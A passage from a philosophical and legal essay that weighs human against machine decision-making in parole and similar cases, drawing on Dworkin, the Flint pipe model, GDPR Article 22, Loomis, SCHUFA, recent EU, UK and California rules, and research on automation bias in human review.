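Bert can do everything a lover does and still not love Ernie. A parole hearing is different, because a machine that changes its ruling because of what the prisoner tells it has taken his words into account. Listening, justifying and correcting are mostly things a judge does, and a judge who does a crossword during the hearing fails to do them, whatever he feels. The behavioural view is therefore strong where the prisoner wants consideration and reasons.

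The behavioural view is weaker where the prisoner wants somebody to take responsibility. A machine can print an apology and repair the damage, but if Keshet is right, it has made no commitment. A supporter of the behavioural view could ask what a commitment would add once the machine has kept its word for years, including when nobody was checking. The best answer is that it would give the prisoner someone to forgive, which probably matters more to some prisoners than to others.

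### What moral agency would not supply

Susienka doubts that we should give a machine our hardest decisions even if it became a moral agent, because it would still lack the obligations that people have to one another. Similarly, the man who sent a courier to his dying aunt would still have broken his promise if he had sent a neighbour capable of real concern.

However, the obligations in Susienka's main examples come from roles that people take on by appointment. A newly hired doctor has duties to her patients from her first day. If a machine could bear obligations, appointing it to a parole board would presumably give it obligations to prisoners. Susienka's doubt is harder to answer if the important obligations come from being fellow citizens or from being vulnerable in the same ways, since an appointment can't give a machine either of these.

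Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also thinks we sometimes have grounds for preferring a human to an artificial moral agent that isn't conscious. She argues that this isn't prejudice in favour of our own species, because some decisions require more than moral agency. She contrasts a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic must decide whether to move a customer with a sick cat at home up the queue, and an artificial moral agent could do this as well as a person. The commander must decide whether to send a soldier on an operation that might kill her, and it matters that he is human because of his relationship with her. A parole decision also has high stakes, but the panel lacks that kind of relationship with the prisoner, whom it may meet only once.

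Semler assumes that an agent without consciousness would have no welfare or rights, so we couldn't wrong it, though it could wrong us. Such a machine would still fail the test of role reversibility, because a prison sentence couldn't harm it. To pass, it would need a life that could go badly, and the criminal law would have to apply to it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson allowed for robot judges in a world with robot defendants, so their original argument would no longer apply there. But the state would have had to create a being that can suffer just to give prisoners such a judge, and that being might object to spending its existence on parole cases.

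The defence from self-government would hold up best. If a machine replaced the board, neither the board's members nor the citizens would decide any longer, however wise and caring the machine was. A machine with moral agency might threaten self-government more than one without it. Kapelner argued that when algorithms decide, nobody rules over anybody, because algorithms have no private will. But a machine with its own commitments would have something like a private will, and people would be subject to it. Making the machine a citizen would entitle it to one vote, but would not entitle it to take over everyone else's share in the decision.

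| Defence | Feature machines lack | Does the defence survive a machine that has it? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person judged | Moral agency, including the self-consciousness and vulnerability that Susienka thinks it needs | Mostly not, unless the prisoner has a claim to the judgment of a fellow human being |
| Individual consideration and reasons | The moral agency needed to take responsibility for a justification | No |
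| A hearing before an equal | Liability under the same law, with a liberty to lose | No, if courts could really try and punish the machine |
| Responsibility and self-government | Membership in the community whose decision it is | Yes, because one new member can't take part on behalf of the others |

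## How many errors a human decision is worth

Suppose a prisoner does lose something when a machine decides his parole, even if it decides correctly. From step two of the parole example onwards, keeping the panel also means more prisoners get the wrong decision. Anyone who wants to keep the panel therefore needs some idea of how many extra wrong decisions a human hearing is worth, or a reason for refusing to say.

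### A sum for the parole board

Nobody has measured how often parole panels or machines would decide wrongly, so the figures here are invented. If a state held 10,000 parole hearings a year and its panels decided 12 percent of them wrongly, they would make 1,200 mistakes. A machine that decided 7 percent wrongly would make 700, so keeping the panels would mean 500 more wrong decisions a year.

Let *v* be the value to a prisoner of having people decide his case, and *h* the harm of a wrong decision. The panels' total benefit is 10,000*v*, and their extra errors do 500*h* of harm. On these figures, people should decide only if *v* is greater than 0.05*h*, that is, if twenty human hearings are worth more than the harm of one wrong decision.

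The harm of an error and the value of a human hearing are easier to compare in days of freedom. If a mistake keeps a prisoner locked up for an extra year, he should prefer a human hearing only if he would serve more than about 18 extra days to have people judge him instead of a machine. Some prisoners probably would, but others wouldn't serve even a few extra hours.

The figure of 0.05 is the gap between the two error rates, so the answer depends on both that gap and the harm of a mistake. The table gives the number of days a human decision must be worth.

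| Gap between panel and machine | Mistake costs a month | Mistake costs a year | Mistake costs ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | less than 1 | about 4 | about 37 |
| 5 percentage points | about 2 | about 18 | about 183 |
| 10 percentage points | 3 | about 37 | 365 |

High stakes seem to favour the machine here, whereas Susienka wants people to make the decisions that matter most in someone's life. She could still be right if *v* rises with the stakes. If a human decision is always worth a tenth of the harm that a mistake would do, the stakes cancel out, and people should decide whenever the gap is below ten percentage points. But if *v* rises more slowly than *h*, the case for the machine gets stronger as decisions get more serious. If a patient would lose thirty years of life to a missed tumour and the gap is five points, a human diagnosis would have to be worth a year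 and a half of her life to justify choosing it over the machine's.

It also matters who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose 400 of the 500 extra mistakes are wrongful refusals that each keep someone in prison for an extra year. The other 100 are wrongful releases, each of which harms other people, on average, as much as five years in prison would. The total harm is then 900 years instead of 500, so a hearing must be worth about 33 days instead of 18. The people whom released prisoners hurt may get nothing from the hearing. A full calculation would also include, as a benefit, whatever citizens and board members gain by continuing to decide.

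Finally, the calculation assumes that every panel gives the prisoner what makes a human decision valuable. If half the panels barely listen, the hearings in which somebody does listen must be worth twice as much to justify the same number of errors.

### Refusing to do the sum

Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by something else, from things with dignity, which cannot. Someone who takes this view of a human decision will refuse to put a number on *v*, because no number of better rulings could make up for an affront to a person's dignity.

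But prisoners whom the panel wrongly holds can also appeal to dignity, so saying that dignity can't be traded for anything doesn't tell us which wrong to prevent. An absolute rule against replacing the panel would also require the state to keep one that got nine cases in ten wrong, which hardly anyone would accept. A more moderate rule would limit the reasons for replacing the panel. The state could replace it to free people who should not be in prison, for example, but not just to save on salaries.

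Another objection is that the benefits and harms fall on different people. One man spends an extra year in prison so that twenty others can have a human hearing, and no one person receives the combined benefit that is supposed to justify this. Replacing the panel with the machine is open to the same objection, because the 500 fewer errors are a net figure. If the two make their mistakes independently, the machine would judge correctly 1,116 prisoners whom the panel would wrong, but it would also wrong 616 whom the panel would judge correctly.

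We can partly answer both groups by considering the choice before anyone knows whose cases will go wrong. With the panel, each prisoner gets a human hearing and an extra 5 percent risk of a wrong decision. If every prisoner would accept that exchange, the unlucky ones have less reason to say the state sacrificed them for other people. But this argument works only if all the prisoners face roughly the same risk.

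### No right to the most accurate trial

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin examined how much accuracy people are entitled to in "Principle, Policy, Procedure", an essay in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). Everyone has a right not to be convicted of a crime they didn't commit. If trials with twenty-five jurors were slightly more accurate than trials with twelve, but much longer and more expensive, a state that kept twelve jurors to save money would convict some innocent people as a result. If that wrongs everyone who stands trial, every legal system is unjust, because none spends enough to make trials as accurate as possible. A state that put accuracy in criminal trials above everything else could never spend money on roads as long as spending it on trials would make them even slightly more accurate.

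Dworkin also rejects the opposite extreme. He imagines a "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the suffering of people convicted by mistake against the savings to everyone else. He thinks this analysis leaves out the *moral harm* of injustice, which an innocent person suffers in addition to the *bare harm* of punishment, such as pain and frustrated plans, even if nobody ever discovers the mistake. If a state executes a sick old man for treason he didn't commit, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is very great. A society that forbids framing people must believe in moral harm, so it can't consistently ignore moral harm when it designs its trials.

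Dworkin concludes that people have no right to the most accurate procedure possible, but that they do have two other rights. The first is to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight. The second is to have the state weigh that risk consistently, so that it doesn't take injustice more seriously in one part of the law than in another. Neither right guarantees a particular error rate.

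The harm *h* in the parole sum must therefore include more than lost time. Dworkin argues that once Congress has specified who should receive social security benefits, those people have a right to them, and officials who mistakenly cut off their benefits do them an injustice. Similarly, if a statute entitles reformed prisoners to release, mistakenly holding one of them for another year is an injustice as well as a loss of time. A human hearing would then have to be worth more than 18 days.

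On Dworkin's view, a state doesn't wrong prisoners merely by using the less accurate of two procedures, which helps a defender of the panel. But the state in his example saved money by keeping twelve jurors, whereas a parole machine would probably be cheaper than the panel as well as more accurate. Dworkin writes that a court refusing a free improvement in accuracy would be valuing the risk of injustice "at almost nothing". The panel's defender can avoid that charge only if a human decision is worth a good deal in itself.

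Dworkin doubted that people suffer a separate moral harm when officials decide their cases without involving them. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe had written that being a person rather than a thing means at least being consulted about what others do with you. Dworkin replied that people may dislike "faceless" decisions, but that their dislike is a bare harm, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include. He thought talk of treating people as persons is at best the conclusion of an argument.

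Dworkin was less sure about a man whom the state punishes without trial for a crime he certainly committed. The man seems to suffer an injustice, even though there was no risk of a mistake. Dworkin didn't explain why, but suggested that it has to do with officials reaching a conclusion that discredits someone morally. Refusing parole because a man hasn't reformed would count as such a conclusion, but miscalculating his pension wouldn't. Still, the punished man lacked a hearing, which the parole machine provides.

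Dworkin thought it fair for a majority to decide how much accuracy to pay for, provided that everyone is about equally likely to face a charge. He accepted that the risk is never exactly equal, but thought the decision could become unfair if some minority faced a much greater one. A public vote to keep the parole panel has this problem, since most voters will never apply for parole. They can enjoy living in a country where people judge one another while prisoners serve the extra years. A vote by prisoners to keep the panel would be better evidence that the exchange is fair, though it would leave out their possible victims.

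### Lead pipes in Flint

Flint shows what can happen when a government gives up accuracy. In 2014 the city began taking its water from a river without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city had to replace the pipes, but its records of which homes had them were poor. Volunteer computer scientists built a model that predicted where the lead was, mainly from each home's age, value and location. Huq describes the city as returning to human decisions under community pressure.

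According to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), crews inspected 8,833 homes through 2017 and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70 percent. In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, worked without the model's predictions. By mid-December it had checked 10,531 properties and found lead pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15 percent. *Getting the Lead Out* (2020), by the model's builders, Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, reports that contractors received $5,000 for each replacement and $3,000 for each dig that found nothing to replace. At those prices, each replacement cost about $6,300 at the earlier success rate and $22,000 at the later one, including unsuccessful digs.

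The fall was partly because the earlier team had worked where lead was most common, and because the city had fewer lead pipes than experts had expected. But the crews were also digging in the wrong places. Between January and August 2018 they dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward they investigated 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. According to a news report quoted by Water Online (2019), an analysis filed in court found that the 2018 method did worse than choosing homes at random.

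Community pressure was one of several possible reasons for the change. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews in every ward and at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents complained when a crew did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. AECOM's project manager told Route Fifty that citizens would not trust a computer model. But the handover between the two teams had gone badly, and the manager had not answered five emails from one of the model's builders. Bridge Michigan reported that it was not known why the city had stopped consulting the university team.

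Residents did not get what Susienka means by a human decision, since nobody reflected on each household and took responsibility for it. Thousands of them did get the reassurance of knowing that their pipes were copper, which they had good reason to want because officials had earlier dismissed their complaints about the water. But families in the Fifth Ward kept their lead pipes for longer as a result. The city could perhaps have reassured people with fewer excavations by publishing the score for each home and digging at a random sample of those that the model rated safe.

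After an environmental group sued, the city agreed to use the model again. The success rate nearly returned to its earlier level in 2019, according to figures from the model's builders.

### A right to a better decision

Some critics of a right to a human decision would replace it with a different right. Huq begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Although the story seems to support a right to a human decision, Huq would rather fix the system that judged Taylor, which would also help people who never find such an official.

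Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent go on to reoffend. Huq must mean more, because a machine that gave every prisoner the average reoffending rate as a score would pass. His right requires sound training data and compliance with the industry's usual standards, and also covers due process, privacy and equality. Officials or auditors could inspect a system's code and test how it behaves in use, instead of having someone reconsider individual cases.

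Huq would exclude machines from decisions where there isn't enough data, where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision is about, or where there is an ethical component. Although he treats parole as a matter of prediction, the last limit might exclude machines from parole decisions if the board must also decide how much punishment is enough. But he bases these limits on what machines can do, so they would not protect the panel at step three.

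Huq says little about what is owed to the few people an excellent system still misjudges. He points out that the criminal law already tolerates some wrongful convictions by requiring proof only beyond reasonable doubt, and he denies that a mistake alone shows that the state has wronged anyone. Dworkin would agree that a state may run the risk of mistakes, but he thinks the person misjudged suffers a moral harm even when the mistake is blameless. Someone in Taylor's position needs a way to get the decision about her reversed, as well as a better system for later applicants. A second machine might make that reversal possible, but a guarantee of good calibration would not.

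The law professor Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, reads Huq as supporting a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Under that right, a government would compare the two for each task and use whichever does better. People would keep making fundamental value choices and deciding highly unusual cases if they do so better than machines. Where machines do better, there is at least an initial case against giving anyone a right to a worse human decision.

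Coglianese adds that many people like having no human involved. Customers who use eBay's automated system for settling disputes are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks people who wait years for an official to decide their case might also prefer a machine, and that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision instead of a human one. But prisoners seeking parole usually have more at stake than eBay customers arguing about a parcel, and they can't choose a different parole system the way customers can choose a different shop.

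Taken literally, a right to a better decision would be too demanding. If a new model cut the error rate from 7 to 6.9 percent, everyone judged by the old one could claim a violation, just as everyone tried by a jury of twelve could demand a jury of twenty-five. A more reasonable version would forbid the state from keeping a worse procedure without a good enough reason. A defender of the panel could accept this and argue that the value of a human decision is such a reason. Coglianese can't reply that only accuracy counts, because he also judges decisions by due process, privacy and equality. He would have to explain why recognition by another person shouldn't count too.

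### Letting each person choose

A state could let each person choose between a human and a machine instead of setting one value of *v* for everybody. Some laws already do this by offering an opt-out. Prisoners who would give up 18 days for a human hearing could then have the panel, and the others could have the machine.

Letting people choose a human over a more accurate machine works well when the person who chooses also bears the risk. Suppose a patient wants her own doctor to examine a mole, although she knows a program would be less likely to miss a cancer. She may be making a mistake, but it is her health, and hardly anyone else can complain. She does need to know how often the doctor and the program are each wrong, preferably for patients like her.

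In parole, the choice can endanger other people. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 prisoners are safe to release and 2,000 are dangerous, and that for both groups the panel is wrong 12 percent of the time and the machine 7 percent. A safe prisoner has a better chance of release with the machine. A dangerous prisoner can get out only by mistake, so he has a better chance with the panel. If they all choose the better chance, the results are as follows.

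| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly released | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel hears everyone | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Machine hears everyone | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Each prisoner chooses | 560 | 240 | 800 |

Letting prisoners choose between the panel and the machine leads to 100 more mistakes than using the machine for everyone, all of them releases of dangerous people. Real prisoners wouldn't sort themselves so neatly, since some dangerous men believe they have reformed and some reformed men want people to hear them. But if the panel learned that dangerous men preferred it, its members might distrust everyone who asked for a hearing, including a harmless man who only wanted to explain himself to another person.

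Huq sees a similar problem with letting people appeal from a machine to a human. He expects appeals from undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, as well as from deserving ones like Catherine Taylor, and he doubts that officials could easily tell them apart. When an official wrongly grants a benefit, the money may no longer be available for someone who needs it.

A state could reduce the danger by having the machine decide whether a prisoner is safe to release and letting him choose who decides everything else, such as whether he has served enough of his punishment. The public would be as safe as with the machine alone, but the prisoner would not get a human decision on what may be the most important question in his case.

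Even a choice that puts nobody else at risk may not be made freely. Suppose the machine can rule today but the panel has a fourteen-month waiting list. A prisoner who would have given up 18 days for a human hearing now has to give up more than a year, if the machine would have released him. Officials who wanted to get rid of the panel could let the waiting list grow. Similarly, American defendants have a right to a jury trial, but most of those convicted plead guilty, often because prosecutors offer them a shorter sentence.

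Huq doubts that individual rights do much to correct an imbalance of power between people and the state. He compares them with privacy rights that depend on consent, which people often give up for a small immediate reward. People also value their privacy differently depending on whether researchers ask what they would pay to protect it or what they would accept to give it up. They might value a human hearing just as inconsistently. More prisoners would probably have the panel if it were automatic than if they had to apply for it.

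Access could also be unequal. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to affect who appeals to a human. If the state charged for panel hearings, a human decision would become a privilege. Or well-advised prisoners might instead choose the machine for its accuracy, leaving the panel to hear those who hadn't understood the choice.

To make the choice real, a state would have to keep waiting times about equal, charge nothing for either option, publish both error rates and pay for independent advice. It would also have to employ enough panel members to hear everyone who might ask for a panel, even in years when hardly anyone did.

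## Human review of machine decisions in law and practice

Governments that worry about machine decisions more often require human review than ban them outright, which they seldom do. Under human review, a machine proposes a decision and a person approves it or can overturn it. Review appears to preserve both the machine's accuracy and whatever value a human decision has. But most defences of human judgment depend on what the reviewer does, and most laws require a person to take part but don't specify what he must do.

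### From a French law to Article 22

A legislator might want a person involved in a decision because that person could catch mistakes, because respect for the dignity of those affected requires it, or because those affected need someone to hear their objections. Lawyers call this last reason contestability. Laws written for these different reasons can look much the same, but a machine that stopped making mistakes would remove the reason for only some of them.

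*From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) traces the right to a human decision to a French law of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated personal profiles in certain decisions about human conduct. The ban applied however accurate the profile was, so a concern for dignity explains it better than a concern for accuracy. A European directive of 1995 included a version of the rule, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in 2016.

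Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, national or EU law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

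The exceptions to the general rule fit poorly with its apparent purpose of protecting dignity. If machine decisions insulted people however good they were, a bank's need to process contracts quickly would be a poor reason to allow them. The safeguards mainly let people contest decisions. Green (2022) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a separate directive puts similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement, so an EU country that wanted a machine to make parole decisions would probably have to pass a law authorizing it.

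Convention 108+, an international treaty on data protection, protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This seems closer to a right to be heard than a right to human involvement. The imagined parole machine might well comply, since it takes the prisoner's testimony into account.

### Loomis and SCHUFA

Article 22 restricts "solely" automated decisions, which leaves open how to handle decisions in which a person takes some part. Courts in Wisconsin and Luxembourg have treated such decisions very differently.

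A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because the program's maker kept its method secret, and that a score derived from data about groups denied him an individualized sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it required each report containing a score to carry warnings about the tool. It also found that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

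The court was concerned with accuracy and individual consideration, and it trusted the judge to supply both. As Green points out, this reasoning is close to contradictory. Judges have no reason to see scores that may never change a sentence, and the scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. The ruling also did little for contestability, since Loomis still couldn't find out how the program had weighed the facts about him.

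If the judge would have chosen the same sentence without the risk score, Loomis got a fully human decision, and a defender of human judgment has no grounds for complaint. But no one, including the judge, can easily know whether that is true. Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. People often don't notice this shift.

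The Court of Justice of the European Union was less willing to assume that a person's involvement means a decision isn't automated. SCHUFA, a German agency, scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders. When a rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the lender would have been unable to explain it.

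The ruling is mostly about contestability, but it also settled how to read Article 22. Shany describes the article as a right to opt out, whereas the court read it as a general prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

The word "strongly" creates a problem for human review as machines improve. A loan officer who knows that the score predicts default better than he does has good reason to draw on it strongly. So the better the machine, the more likely a sensible person's decision is to count in law as the machine's.

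### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what reviewers need. Article 14 requires companies to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The main purpose of this oversight is to prevent harm, including harm from mistakes. Green quotes the European Commission's claim that human oversight is "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks" to safety and fundamental rights.

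The Act comes closer to a non-instrumental defence of human judgment in its treatment of courts. Its high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, and its preamble states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The preamble guides how courts read the Act but is not binding by itself. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports a compromise text that postponed the duties for listed uses such as this one to 2 December 2027. The EU adopted the AI part of that package in June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

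Another part of the package, known as the digital omnibus, could have changed Article 22 itself. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that machine decisions could become normal in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Member states seem to have shared some of these concerns, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text no longer appeared to include the changes to the structure of Article 22.

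The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers the definition of personal data, scientific research and cookies, but not Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

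Britain now permits automated decisions more broadly than the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a rule that lets organizations use machines to make most significant decisions. They must tell people about such a decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Parliament has kept the right to contest a machine decision but largely given up the idea that such a decision is objectionable in itself. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated unless a person's involvement was "meaningful", which should make it harder to avoid the safeguards by having somebody click a button.

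On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), merely approving the machine's decision won't be enough, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

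Requiring corroboration mainly serves accuracy, and does so imperfectly, because a manager who must find support for a dismissal will look for evidence against the worker. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* gives performance reviews as an example of suitable evidence, and many good employees have at least one bad review. The manager could comply without asking whether the worker ought to lose her job. A rule meant to protect dignity would require him to ask that question and tell her his answer. California came closer to such a rule in medicine. Assembly Bill 1979, which Newsom signed the same day, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

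### An emerging human right

Shany thinks the right to a human decision is becoming a human right in international law. It would then belong to everyone, nobody could lose it through their status or conduct, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as by officials. The rule about conduct matters a good deal for prisoners. Existing versions of the right often appear in laws about consumers or personal data, but a human right would cover a convicted murderer on the same terms as a loan applicant.

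Shany's evidence is that the right has spread well beyond Europe. China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation of certain automated decisions and reject them, and an African Union treaty that includes the right came into force in 2023. Portugal, Spain and Italy have also included it in non-binding charters of digital rights. Shany also finds that lawmakers defend the right by appealing to due process, equality and dignity, much as they defend established human rights.

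But governments agree less than the number of laws suggests. Shany acknowledges that some of these laws ban certain decisions, others let people opt out and others offer an appeal, so governments may agree more on the wording than on the right itself. They have also copied one another. Green's survey of 41 policies found that 20, including laws in Argentina, Kenya and South Africa, followed the GDPR in restricting solely automated decisions. A country may borrow another's text because the text is convenient or because its own companies trade with Europe.

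In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Ober and Tasioulas propose a philosophical version of the right. Machines would not make certain decisions at all, and where they may decide, people could choose a human instead or appeal to one. The right would cover decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as hiring, sentencing, welfare and priority for medical treatment. Ober and Tasioulas leave the exact list to democratic debate and expect it to vary between cultures. They leave open the possibility of AI judges in some cases.

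Their main reasons are explainability, accountability and solidarity. They define an explanation as a justification that actually caused the decision. Their example is Lex Machina, a system that predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, partly from the names of the judge and the parties. A litigant who lost because of his name would have been given a correct prediction but no justification. They also distinguish a judge's accountability for a ruling from the "diffuse and distal" accountability of whoever chose to install the machine.

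An appeal to a human serves these values less fully than a human decision from the start, because only those who appeal get a person to explain the outcome and answer for it. Tasioulas has elsewhere stressed the right to have a human decide from the start, and his reasons seem to favour that right over a right of appeal. The argument for accepting a right of appeal instead is largely practical. Ober and Tasioulas cite backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A litigant who would otherwise wait ten years for a judge might reasonably accept a machine's ruling now, with the option of appealing to a human.

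### What reviewers do

Whichever version a government adopts, it needs people who can review machine decisions, and Green argues that people mostly can't. Besides the 20 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, he found 14 that emphasize human discretion and 7 that require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the 7 define "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be free to disagree with the machine, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

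Green finds little evidence that human review improves decisions. People are usually free to disagree with a machine already, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and in one study transparency made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

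Automation bias means relying too much on a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of the pilots who used it shut the engine down, although their instruments showed that the advice was wrong. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

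Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, a person doesn't check available evidence. In the *strong* form, he considers evidence against the machine's advice and follows the advice anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, first alone and then with help from AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the machine's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times.

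On the non-instrumental defences, weak and strong automation bias fail the prisoner in different ways. Like the judge with the crossword, a parole reviewer with weak automation bias never considers the prisoner. A reviewer with strong automation bias considers him and reaches a view, but that view has no effect. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this kind of deference compromises the reviewer's autonomy as well as his duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high.

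Some of these problems may be solvable. People do better when they must commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's, according to research that Green reviews. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that interrupts users to make them reflect or gives them reasons to doubt its advice. The hotline workers in Allegheny County also caught many of their tool's mistakes, as Green acknowledges. But forming their own assessments first didn't protect the pathologists. Most of this research also concerns older systems, while a reviewer today may face a language model that can generate arguments for its mistakes.

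### Checking a better judge

Even an alert, well-trained reviewer has a deeper problem at step two of the parole example, where the machine makes fewer mistakes than he does. Green notes that governments usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions. In a 2019 paper on what they call the control problem, John Zerilli and colleagues add that people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, since someone who hardly ever finds a mistake stops looking.

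Some official guidance tries to prevent this by treating a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. That gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of appearances. In the earlier example, a machine decides 7 percent of 10,000 cases wrongly. If reviewers overturned 1,000 of its rulings at random, they would correct about 70 mistakes and make 930 new ones. The total would rise from 700 to 1,560, more than the 1,200 mistakes the panels would make without a machine. Overturning rulings reduces mistakes only if more than half of the changes are right.

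A conscientious reviewer might instead study each case and reach his own conclusion before looking at the machine's. If he is wrong 12 percent of the time and his mistakes are independent of the machine's, they will agree in about 8,270 of the 10,000 cases. In those cases he can sincerely adopt the ruling as his own, as Susienka requires. The prisoner gets a human judgment, but the state saves none of the reviewer's time.

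In the other 1,730 or so cases, he has to choose between his own judgment and the machine's. The machine will be right in about 64 percent of them, so if he cares only about accuracy he should defer every time. But if he thinks a prisoner should be released and signs the refusal because the machine is usually right, he is endorsing the procedure rather than the refusal. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much more reliable than people at something they can't verify. That makes the reviewer's choice defensible, but it doesn't give the prisoner someone who endorses the refusal itself.

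Human review can't combine the machine's full accuracy with a human judgment in every case. It can come fairly close if the reviewer does as much work as deciding alone would take, because the two aims conflict only when the reviewer and the machine disagree.

### Taking the blame

A reviewer who can't do the job may still be useful to his employer, because he can take the blame when things go wrong. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has warned that people put in charge of automated systems may do little more than that. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

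Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the police for relying on it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies were responsible for the system being in use, and the detective had no say in that.

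People can also shift blame to machines. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think tools like COMPAS were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. A judge who releases a man with a high risk score will have to justify the decision if the man commits a crime, while a judge who follows the score can cite it as a reason. Doctors in the United States face similar pressure from NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. Those who depart from its recommendations risk gaining a reputation for overprescribing and possibly losing their licences.

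A reviewer with five minutes per file can be punished for a decision but can't justify it, while another could perhaps justify a decision but uses the score to avoid making one. Both patterns undermine answerability. When a prisoner asks why he is still in prison, the official may say that the machine decided, and the ministry may say that the official decided.

These failures help explain why Adam-Prassl thinks the right to a human decision hasn't worked. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". Green wants to shift attention from reviewers to institutions by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

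Public approval would serve self-government better than a tired reviewer does, because citizens would decide whether to use the machine at all. It would also make the leaders who choose the system responsible for it. But no person would have judged the individual prisoner's case. A defender of human judgment can also reply to Adam-Prassl that a rule satisfied by a quick signature never protected dignity. The failure of such rules is a reason to demand either real judgment, which requires much more time and effort, or no human review at all.

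### Four ways to divide the work

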